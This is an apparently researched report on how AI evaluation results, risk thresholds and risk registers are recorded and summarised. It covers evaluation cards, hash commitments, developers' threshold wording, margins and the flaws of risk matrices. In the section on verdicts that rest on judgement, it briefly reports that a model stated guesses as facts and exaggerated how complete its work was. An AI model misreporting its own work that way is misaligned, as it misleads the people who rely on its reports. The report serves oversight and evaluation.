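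The software first has to work out which records refer to the same model, since one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It also traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500.

The website then calculates four signals for readers. The creators applied them to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

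| Signal | What it checks | What the audit found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record has the basic settings for repeating the test | 96.5% of results lack at least one | Ignores hardware and random seeds |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields are filled in for a benchmark | The median benchmark has 10.7% | Measures how much is there, not how good it is |
| Provenance and risk | Who reported the result, and which risks the benchmark carries | Only one party reported 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs | Relies on what reporters state about themselves and on automatically generated risk labels |
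| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between set-ups or reporters | 94 of 181 groups with several reporters do | Ignores chance variation |

The last weakness could explain some of the disagreements. If two testers gave Model A different sets of 150 questions of equal difficulty, chance alone would make their scores differ by more than five percentage points in over a third of such comparisons.

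The reproducibility figures may also overstate how much is unreported. For 180 model–benchmark pairs, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. *Evaluation Cards* treats such gaps as a feature of public reporting, but a setting that a developer published in a PDF would also count as missing if nobody copied it into the database. The audit is therefore strong evidence that machine-readable records are incomplete, but weaker evidence about what developers have published elsewhere.

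Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists the missing settings and explains how conflicting tests differed. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, states the same problem in one sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Neither view gives a grade. The people interviewed were generally positive, and one said the cards save a huge amount of time. However, the creators have not yet systematically tested how well readers understand the cards. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* now offers separate guides for researchers, policymakers, developers, journalists and the public.

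### Two proposals

EvalCards, proposed by Dhar and colleagues in November 2025, has a similar name but is a short form for people to fill in. It lists the languages and types of input tested, the results for abilities and safety, and any outside risk assessment. Dhar and colleagues completed it for three models using public documents. For Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini 2.0 Flash, every safety entry is "N.A.", meaning that Dhar and colleagues found no published result. Google had mentioned an internal safety review of the Gemini model without giving its findings. For OLMo 2, the only safety entry is an average of 80.6 across six datasets, with no separate scores. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and want studies of how long it takes to complete and whether readers understand it.

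The Red Hat proposal from Sidhpurwala and colleagues borrows two tools from software security. A software bill of materials lists every component of a program so that users can check for faulty ones. The CVE system gives each publicly known security flaw its own number so that everyone can identify it the same way. The proposed "Hazard-Aware System Card" would list the models in an AI system, with their versions, and number the system's safety hazards.

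In the group's made-up example, users get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the hazard ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter and publishes a new version of the card that links the hazard to the fix. Software would generate most of the card while building the system, so keeping the card up to date would take less work. The software could also block a release if a listed hazard had no recorded response.

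Red Hat has published a sample schema and demonstration code, but the card remains a proposal. The numbering would work best with a central body like the one that runs CVE. Without one, the group suggests that companies number their own hazards, but admits that the numbers could overlap and cause confusion. Fixes may also be less permanent than in ordinary software. The hazard in the example is a new variant of a known one, and a filter that stops it may not stop the next variant.

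### What does not fit into fields

Batzner and colleagues say their format works best for text-based tests of a single model. It only partly supports tests that use images or audio, human preference ratings, or groups of interacting models. Expert red-teaming is even harder to record this way. A file can hold the number of hours and successful attacks, but the most useful finding may be an expert's explanation of why an attack worked and who else could repeat it. A text field can store that explanation, but a program can't easily compare it with another team's.

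Judgements of risk have the same problem. Every Eval Ever can store "low", "medium" and "high" as numbered levels, so a program could detect that Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The program could not determine whether the reasons were good, or whether another company's "low" meant the same thing.

If a field in an evaluation record is blank, a reader can't tell whether the developer withheld the information or never recorded it. Under ISED's advice on dangerous material, for example, many transcripts from biological weapons tests would stay private. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest generating a public and an internal card from the same data. This would keep the two consistent, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer about what it had left out.

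A file can also pass every automatic check and still describe a bad test. OpenAI's flawed protein test, in which a variable name gave away a clue, produced a score of 0.0%, which an automatic check would accept as a valid number. Converting records between formats can also add errors. If an lm-eval-harness log has no score for a question, the Every Eval Ever converter marks the answer wrong in the file of individual answers.

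### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash can show whether someone has altered a file, which automatic checks don't. The "checksum" in Model A's record is a hash of the file of individual answers. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

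A developer can therefore commit to a file without revealing it, by publishing the file's hash with the model report or sending the hash to a regulator. An auditor who later receives the file recalculates the hash and compares it with the original. A match shows that the file has not changed since the developer handed over the hash. If the developer had kept the only copy of the hash, it could have edited the file and replaced the hash too. Every Eval Ever also accepts MD5, an older hash function that is unsuitable here because a dishonest developer could prepare two different files with the same MD5 hash and later produce whichever it preferred.

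A matching hash does not show that the original file was accurate or complete. If Model A's developer had run the test three times and kept only the run with the lowest score, the hash of that file would still match. A reader who knew that the test had 150 questions would notice if the file had only 130 answers, but could not tell from the file that two runs were missing.

In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Audrey Tang (2026) points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that a transcript is complete, or even that the tested model is the one they are using. Tang proposes that developers publish a hash identifying each version of a model. They would also run the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify what it ran, and store full transcripts there. They would place a copy of the model in escrow and release it on a schedule fixed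 in advance, so that anyone could later check the hash and transcripts.

A developer could still run a test elsewhere first and record only the run it preferred. Publishing a list of planned tests and runs beforehand would make a missing result easier to notice. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a plan, but the field was completed 0.0% of the time in its audit.

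## How should results be summarised against risk thresholds?

Even if a developer records every planned test and run, a release committee can't decide from hundreds of separate results. It needs a summary that shows, for each risk, how the evidence compares with the threshold in the developer's safety framework. Each entry has six fields:

- **Threshold:** its exact wording, with the version and date of the framework.
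- **Tests:** every evaluation that bears on the threshold, including any with unclear results.
- **Rule-out line:** its value, and the date the developer chose it.
- **Result:** the score and its uncertainty.
- **Verdict:** ruled out, not ruled out, or crossed.
- **Action:** the safeguards, restrictions or further tests that follow.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card contains most of this information, spread over about 30 pages. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a condensed version looks like this:

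| | Known chemical and biological weapons | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Can replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically |
| Main lines | 0.80 on two long virology tasks; 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test | 75th percentile of human participants in RNA design; ESM-2's score in the Dyno virus-shell test | A sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI |
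| Result | 0.81 and 0.87; 0.58 | Above both lines | No such doubling; not close to replacing senior staff |
| Verdict | Treated as crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Action | Filters, access controls, a bug bounty and protection of the weights | Broader biology safeguards as a precaution | None triggered |

In the middle column, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold even though it scored above both lines. In the RNA test, a model is given measurements of RNA sequences, then predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing a novel weapon, so a high score does not settle whether the model crossed the threshold, though a low score would have been reassuring.

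### Three verdicts

In the invented example, biologists advising the developer estimate that a model scoring below 50% on the second troubleshooting test could not give a novice substantial help. Model A scored 62%, with an interval of 54% to 69%. The whole interval is above 50%, so the developer can't rule out that Model A could give a novice substantial help.

However, the score does not show that Model A has crossed the threshold. A novice with good written advice might still contaminate the samples, fail to obtain the materials or not know what to ask. To show that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer would need direct evidence of substantial help, such as a large gain for novices in a human uplift trial that used harmless laboratory tasks.

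If the summary allowed only "crossed" and "not crossed", a developer with inconclusive results would have to give a misleading answer. Reporting "not crossed" would make an open question look like a reassuring finding. Reporting "crossed" would imply evidence that the developer doesn't have, and readers couldn't tell whether the developer was being cautious or had demonstrated a danger.

A verdict can change as a model's release approaches. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its 3 September system card, OpenAI placed the model at its "Critical" level. A summary that allowed only "threshold reached" or "threshold not reached" could not have recorded the August position accurately.

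Anthropic already uses something close to a third verdict. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the known-weapons threshold, so it applies the safeguards as if the model does. When tested on running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's manipulation thresholds. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets.

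The company also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This is reasonable for its own release decision, but other readers may still need to know, for instance to judge what would happen if someone stole the weights and ran the model without its filters.

A summary also has to explain how several tests lead to one verdict. If making a weapon requires five steps, reliable evidence that a model can't help with one of them may be enough to rule out the threat, even if the model does well on the others. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, far short of the "low concern" line of ten. But Anthropic did not use this result to rule out help with known weapons. The automatic grading can reject designs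 that might work and pass others that would not, and the company plans to retire the test.

### Safety margins

Model A's entry gave a rule-out line of 40%, which is the biologists' estimate of 50% minus a ten-point safety margin. The developer added the margin because users may find better prompts after the release and because the biologists could be wrong.

Suppose a different model answered 60 of the 150 questions correctly, for a score of 40% with a 95% Wilson interval of 33% to 48%. The developer could rule out the ability with a line of 50%, because the whole interval is below it, but not if the margin lowered the line to 40%. If the developer requires the whole interval to be below the line, a model can pass with up to 62 correct answers when the line is 50%, but only up to 48 when it is 40%.

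| Field | Biological weapons (all details invented) | Cyberattacks (all details invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Gives a novice substantial help in making a known weapon | Can break into a well-protected company network without human help |
| Test | 150 troubleshooting questions | 40 simulated network attacks |
| Rule-out line | 40%: an estimate of 50%, minus a 10-point margin | 25%: an estimate of 35%, minus a 10-point margin |
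| Result | 62% (54% to 69%) | 3 of 40, or 7.5% (3% to 20%) |
| Verdict | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Action | Apply the safeguards for a crossed threshold; run a trial with novices | Usual safeguards; test again after any major upgrade |

Nobody has a reliable way to choose the size of the margin. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer. The company replaced this buffer in October 2024 with informal estimates of how much models might improve, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely. Google DeepMind used a separate "alert threshold" in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the more serious one, so the company treated the result as an early warning.

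A larger margin also produces more false alarms, and the safeguards they trigger may block legitimate work. A developer that applies the same safeguards to "not ruled out" and "crossed" therefore has a commercial reason to keep the margin small, which is another reason to publish the margin.

### How companies word their thresholds

Companies set different thresholds, even for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on speed. The company would consider it met if AI progress became twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and if automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one, so models that normally improve by a factor of nine in a year would improve by a factor of 81.

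OpenAI's 2025 framework set a different threshold for AI that improves itself. It was met if a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, took one-fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months. A company progressing three times as fast because of AI could be above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's.

The wording of Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was less specific. It linked critical capability levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. Most risks had a single level, whereas OpenAI distinguishes "High" from "Critical". The framework also described its levels for misaligned models as exploratory and set no criteria for how much risk from such models Google DeepMind would accept.

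These descriptions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The SaferAI researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 risk-management criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

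The results on thresholds were especially weak:

- Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting measurable danger levels. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful.
- None scored above 10% for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.
- All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not what probability of such harm would be too high.

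A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods needed for that part may not exist yet.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, not what they do or whether their thresholds are sensible. A company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the rewritten 2026 version. Still, readers can easily check the finding about vague wording, because Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations behind each score.

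The action field is often vague too. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and probably includes enough security to stop well-resourced groups from stealing the weights, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone. A summary should therefore list only the action the developer has promised.

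### From capability thresholds to risk tiers

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who uses the model and what protections are in place. Risk tiers are meant to include these factors. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They discussed sorting risks by likelihood and severity of harm into categories such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with a planned response.

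Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where possible. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. They consider cyberattacks a good place to start, because security specialists have long experience of measuring such risks, companies already report incidents, and small harms are likely to appear before large ones. Where numbers are impossible, they would use scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones, and they would use capability-based tiers only as a last resort.

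An invented calculation shows both the appeal of numbers and the difficulty. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, and Model A raises each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The expected number of extra deaths is:

**20 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 400 a year**

A safeguard that stopped half the groups from using the model would reduce this to 200, so the developer could compare the benefit with the cost. But if the increase could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percentage point, the estimate ranges from 20 to 2,000. A troubleshooting score of 62% does little to narrow that range. Numerical tiers for biological weapons would therefore currently seem more precise than they are, unless the developer also published the range and the assumptions behind it.

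Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that capability tests have weaknesses too. The tests can miss dangers when a model is strong in some areas and weak in others, and they give only a lower bound on what it can do. The memo's support for numerical estimates is not independent of the SaferAI assessment, because Campos, Murray and Papadatos worked on both.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define their own tiers for each serious risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though developers may add its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer has planned for the next step, and the developer must allow a safety margin. Because the Code doesn't set the thresholds between tiers, two companies can both follow it and still reach different verdicts on the same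 model.

Vanschoren (2025) makes a related proposal in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about which models should count as posing "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, a label that brings stricter duties. Vanschoren would consider both a model's capability and its results on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour, because a weaker model may readily help with an attack even if a very capable one is well behaved. To limit costs, only models above a capability threshold, or intended for high-risk uses, would go through the most demanding safety tests.

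Under the cost limit, a weaker model with a harmful tendency could go without the demanding tests if its developer did not intend it for a high-risk use, which is where the proposal should be most useful. The benchmarks are also less mature than capability tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of them narrow and many with unreliable questions written by AI models, and recommends red-teaming as well. The useful part of the idea for a threshold summary is to report ability and behaviour separately, so that Model A's scores on the earlier test with and without refusal training would appear as two results.

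### When tests become too easy

A rule-out line is useful only while some models can still score below it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 and other recent Claude models score far above Anthropic's line, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

The problem is more serious in AI research. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its August 2026 assessment of an unreleased model, "Model 2", than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

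A developer can build harder tests, but this takes time, and newer models may soon beat those too. In the meantime, the summary should state that the old test can no longer rule anything out. If the developer drops the test instead, readers may not notice that the evidence has weakened.

### Verdicts that rest on judgement

When tests stop being informative, developers rely more on judgement. Anthropic's main reason for its verdict on automated research was that its staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. They reported that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to check important claims. The company also uses internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but has removed many of these from the public version of its risk report.

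Staff experience counts as evidence because researchers who use a model every day see it handle long, messy projects that no benchmark includes. But it gives no score to compare with a threshold, outsiders can't repeat the observations, and the people judging the model work for the company that wants to release it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluator METR criticised a staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the report's argument overlooked the danger of large speed-ups before full automation.

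The novel-weapons verdict also depends on how people weigh mixed evidence. In one exercise, five PhD biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team of non-specialists beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

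Someone worried about the threshold could take this as a sign that the model was already replacing expertise. Anthropic accepts that the non-specialists largely closed the gap, but notes that specialists still spotted technical problems the model had missed. The exercise also did not compare the teams with the world-leading experts that the threshold refers to. Anthropic gave more weight to its red-teaming, in which experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. None gave a 4, the level of a world-leading expert, and they found that the model rarely produced new ideas.

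Some of those weaknesses may have been more pronounced in the version used for red-teaming, which had its safeguards removed. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. "Not crossed" is a defensible reading of the evidence, but it is a weaker claim than "ruled out", and a summary with three verdicts would distinguish the two.

Developers can make such judgements easier to check by setting a cutoff for them too. For example, Anthropic could have stated before the exercise how close the non-specialists' scores had to be to the specialists' to count as evidence of substitution.

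### Thresholds that change

A developer can also change the verdict by changing the threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have been a strong reason to say the models had crossed the threshold.

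The new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (release date from MCNAIR). This timing invites suspicion that the company changed the threshold to get a better verdict. It doesn't show that the company did so, but the wording alone can't rule it out. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the new threshold covers only one way a model could contribute to a novel weapon, replacing scarce experts, and leaves out others. For example, a model might help a team that already has such an expert work much faster.

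Anthropic says it changed the wording to better match the danger it is concerned about. The new wording also leaves far less room for interpretation than "significantly help" did. According to the footnotes, the "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, the "small number" of specialists it would otherwise have to recruit from is roughly hundreds, and "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also applied broader biology safeguards to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without concluding that either had crossed the threshold, so the rewording did not leave those models with only the older protections.

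Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same, because the trend might continue. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

These changes reflect a broader view that developers can't specify tests far ahead. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its system of tests fixed in advance. It argued that such tests may miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Its current policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low.

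This is a good reason not to fix a test years before anyone uses it, but a weaker reason not to choose a rule-out line shortly before testing a particular model, when the developer already knows which test it will run. Anthropic chooses rule-out lines this way for several of its own tests. The flexibility also has a drawback because, as the company acknowledges, different developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

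Stelling and colleagues describe a less transparent change at xAI. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its earlier policies online and provides marked-up comparisons for many updates, so readers can at least see what changed and judge the explanation.

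A developer that improves the wording of a threshold should show the verdicts under the old and new wording side by side for the next model it tests. Suppose Model A's developer changed "substantial help" to "enough help for a novice to succeed without an expert". The same test results might give a verdict of "not ruled out" under both. But if the planned trial later showed that novices did much better with Model A and still needed an expert to finish, the model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

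## What belongs in a risk register for an AI model?

Model A's threshold summary has only two entries because its developer's framework has only two thresholds. A risk register also includes risks that neither threshold covers, such as Model A deleting years of customer records when a business asks it to tidy up its files. This risk gets a row even if the developer has no test for it. Each row lists who is responsible for the risk and stays open after the release for as long as the risk needs attention.

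Risks like this are easy to miss. Most of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored got close to zero for finding previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that many frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They pay less attention to how customers set up the model and connect it to other software, the source of the risk to the customer records.

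### Where registers come from

Organisations kept risk registers long before they used them for AI models. A 2009 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a register as a "record of information about identified risks", according to the *Risk Register* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary. Under ISO's 2008 standard for oil and gas production, each entry should typically describe the risk and the planned action, and give a responsible party, a due date and a status.

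The general process comes from ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. An organisation sets its criteria, identifies its risks, analyses them, decides which are acceptable and reduces the rest, recording the results as it goes. Ziosi and colleagues follow these stages in their survey and list the unsolved problems at each one. They leave out recording and reporting to keep the scope manageable, so the survey includes a lot about the contents of a register but little about its format.

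The US standards agency NIST (2020) published a register for cybersecurity risks, including a version that software can read. The current edition is in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Its sample template has 12 columns, including the likelihood and impact of each risk, the response and its cost, an owner and a status. Each important system has its own register, and the organisation combines these into a shorter list for its senior leaders.

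AI developers can't use this template unchanged, because it measures risk to the organisation's own goals. One of its examples is a hurricane that floods a data centre and costs the company revenue. An AI model can do most of its harm to people outside the company, so a developer following the template could rank damage to its reputation above deaths. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise a different standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

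### The columns and Model A's row

| Column | What it contains | Model A's entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent label | BIO-01 |
| Threat model | Who uses the model, how, and what harm follows | A novice uses Model A to solve laboratory problems, then makes and releases a known biological weapon |
| Evidence for | Findings that suggest the risk is real | 62% on troubleshooting questions without refusal training; biologists estimate that the danger starts at 50% |
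| Evidence against | Findings that suggest it is small | 31% on an earlier test with refusal training; novices may still fail at hands-on work |
| Safeguards | Measures already in place | Refusal training, content filters, account bans, protection of the weights |
| Before safeguards | Likelihood and severity if none of them worked | One extra attack every 25 years (range: 5 to 500); 10,000 deaths |
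| After safeguards | Likelihood and severity with them in place | One extra attack every 50 years (range: 6 to 5,000); 10,000 deaths |
| Confidence | How far to trust the estimates | Low: no data from novices |
| Owner | The person accountable for the risk | Head of biosecurity |
| Review trigger | Events that reopen the assessment | Trial results, a new jailbreak or a major upgrade; otherwise every six months |
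| Status | What is happening now | Open: safeguards in place, novice trial under way |

The threat model has to be specific enough to analyse. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry that is too vague, and "biological risk" would be too vague as well. They recommend describing the cause, the conditions that make the event possible, what it would affect and the result.

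The likelihood comes from the earlier calculation of expected deaths. Its invented figures, 20 groups a year and a 0.2-percentage-point rise in each group's chance of success, give 0.04 extra attacks a year, or one every 25 years. The developer's best guess is that the safeguards stop half the groups, which doubles the interval to 50 years. The severity stays the same because a filter doesn't make the attacks that still happen less deadly.

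The safeguards also make the estimate less certain. Without them, the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest. The developer thinks they could stop from 20% to 90% of the groups, so with them the highest estimate is 800 times the lowest. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. A register that gave only the estimate with safeguards would not show how much the developer relies on them.

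Some rows depend on others. Quinn and colleagues suggest that a register that lists a website failure and a help-desk failure may need a third row for both happening at once. For Model A, theft of the weights needs its own row, linked to BIO-01, because it would undo most of the safeguards in BIO-01.

NIST's template has no columns for evidence, confidence or review triggers. It puts background such as assumptions and assessment dates in a separate "risk detail record", which keeps the register short. An AI register can also link to longer records, but it should show these three items in the row itself. A reader who sees only a likelihood of 4% can't tell whether it came from decades of accident data or from three experts' guesses, and the accident data deserves more trust.

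The owner is accountable for the risk, though someone else may run the safeguards day to day. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks from AI developers, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic's framework described a similar role in detail. Seven of the 12 also scored 0% on internal audit. An owner may want to close a row that makes their team look bad, so someone outside the team should have to approve the closure.

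### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Many registers rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores and sort the risks by the result. The highest possible score is 25. Suppose Model A's developer used this invented scale:

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.01% | None |
| 2 | 0.01% to 1% | 1 to 99 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 9,999 |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | 10,000 to 999,999 |
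| 5 | Above 50% | 1 million or more |

For four invented entries, these scores and the expected deaths (likelihood times deaths) give very different results:

| Entry | Likelihood | Deaths | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophe | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 1,000 |
| Common accident | 90% | 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 9 |
| BIO-01 before safeguards | 4% | 10,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 400 |
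| BIO-01 after safeguards | 2% | 10,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 200 |

The catastrophe and the accident have the same score, although the catastrophe has more than 100 times as many expected deaths. BIO-01 scores higher than the catastrophe with less than half its expected deaths. The safeguards halve the risk in BIO-01 but don't change its score.

The scores only rank the categories. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, an article on a method hospitals use to anticipate failures, explains that a 4 on such a scale is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. On the invented scale, moving from a severity of 4 to 5 can mean 100 times as many deaths but raises the total score by only a quarter.

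A risk matrix is a table that assigns a rating, such as "low" or "high", to each combination of likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. When severe risks are rare and mild ones are common, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

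A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, even when it has only two levels. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 rates "medium", because one of the two is high. A risk with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 rates "low", because neither is. But multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.065 for the "medium" risk and 0.14 for the "low" one, so the matrix puts them in the wrong order.

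Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the criticism on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. However, the matrix did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order, and made that error only when they added artificial data points to fill a gap in the middle of the range. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

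AI risks probably fit the troublesome pattern too, since wrong answers are common and mostly harmless, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and catastrophic. A developer could still use a matrix to start a discussion, but shouldn't use it to decide which risks to work on first. Cox also argues that matrix categories can't show how best to divide a budget. One risk may cost far more to reduce than another with the same rating, so NIST's column for the cost of the response is worth keeping.

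### Ranges, scenarios and false precision

The main alternative is to state the likelihood as a probability over a fixed period and the harm as a number, with a range for each. Quinn and colleagues prefer such quantitative methods where possible. They give an example curve that shows a fictional organisation's chance of losing at least a given amount in a year, which is about 38% for $5 million. A companion guide, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), covers ways to produce such estimates, including three-point estimates, which use a low, a likely and a high value, and event trees, which trace what could follow from a first event.

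A curve or a set of scenarios can show how much harm varies around the average. The average of 10,000 deaths in BIO-01 could mean that every attack kills about 10,000 people, or that nine attacks in ten kill 100 people and the tenth kills 99,100. In the second case, the developer has to prepare for a far worse event. Ziosi and colleagues make the related point that a risk from AI may involve a family of scenarios that affect one another, with no single dominant scenario.

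Researchers can also build a risk estimate from test results. They choose a few representative scenarios, split each into steps and estimate how each step would go without AI. They then use benchmark scores to estimate how much a model changes each step, and combine the results. One group has applied the method to nine types of cyber risk. The method's weak point is that the link between benchmark scores and real attacks remains hard to establish.

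Like numerical risk tiers, these estimates can look more exact than they are, because "one extra attack every 25 years" comes from multiplying two guesses. NIST's preference for numbers also relies on plentiful data, which exists for cybersecurity but not for some AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control over AI has no relevant history, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as clear estimates.

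Going back to scores from 1 to 5 would not help, because they depend on the same guesses and make those guesses harder to see. If a developer can't defend even a wide range, it should describe the scenario in words instead of giving a number, and say what evidence would make it more or less worried.

As Ziosi and colleagues summarise it, the EU's Code of Practice lets a developer report a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. "Moderate", "unlikely" combined with "high impact", or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros would all be acceptable. They found no specific guidance on how to present such estimates so that readers can use them and still see the uncertainty. If one company reports a risk as "moderate" and another reports a 1% to 5% chance of €1 billion in damage, a regulator can't tell which risk is larger.

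### Public catalogues and private registers

The best-known public list of AI risks is MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects risks from existing frameworks and classifies them in two ways. The first classification covers how, when and why a risk occurs. The second groups risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 23 subdomains (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Updates*, 2024).

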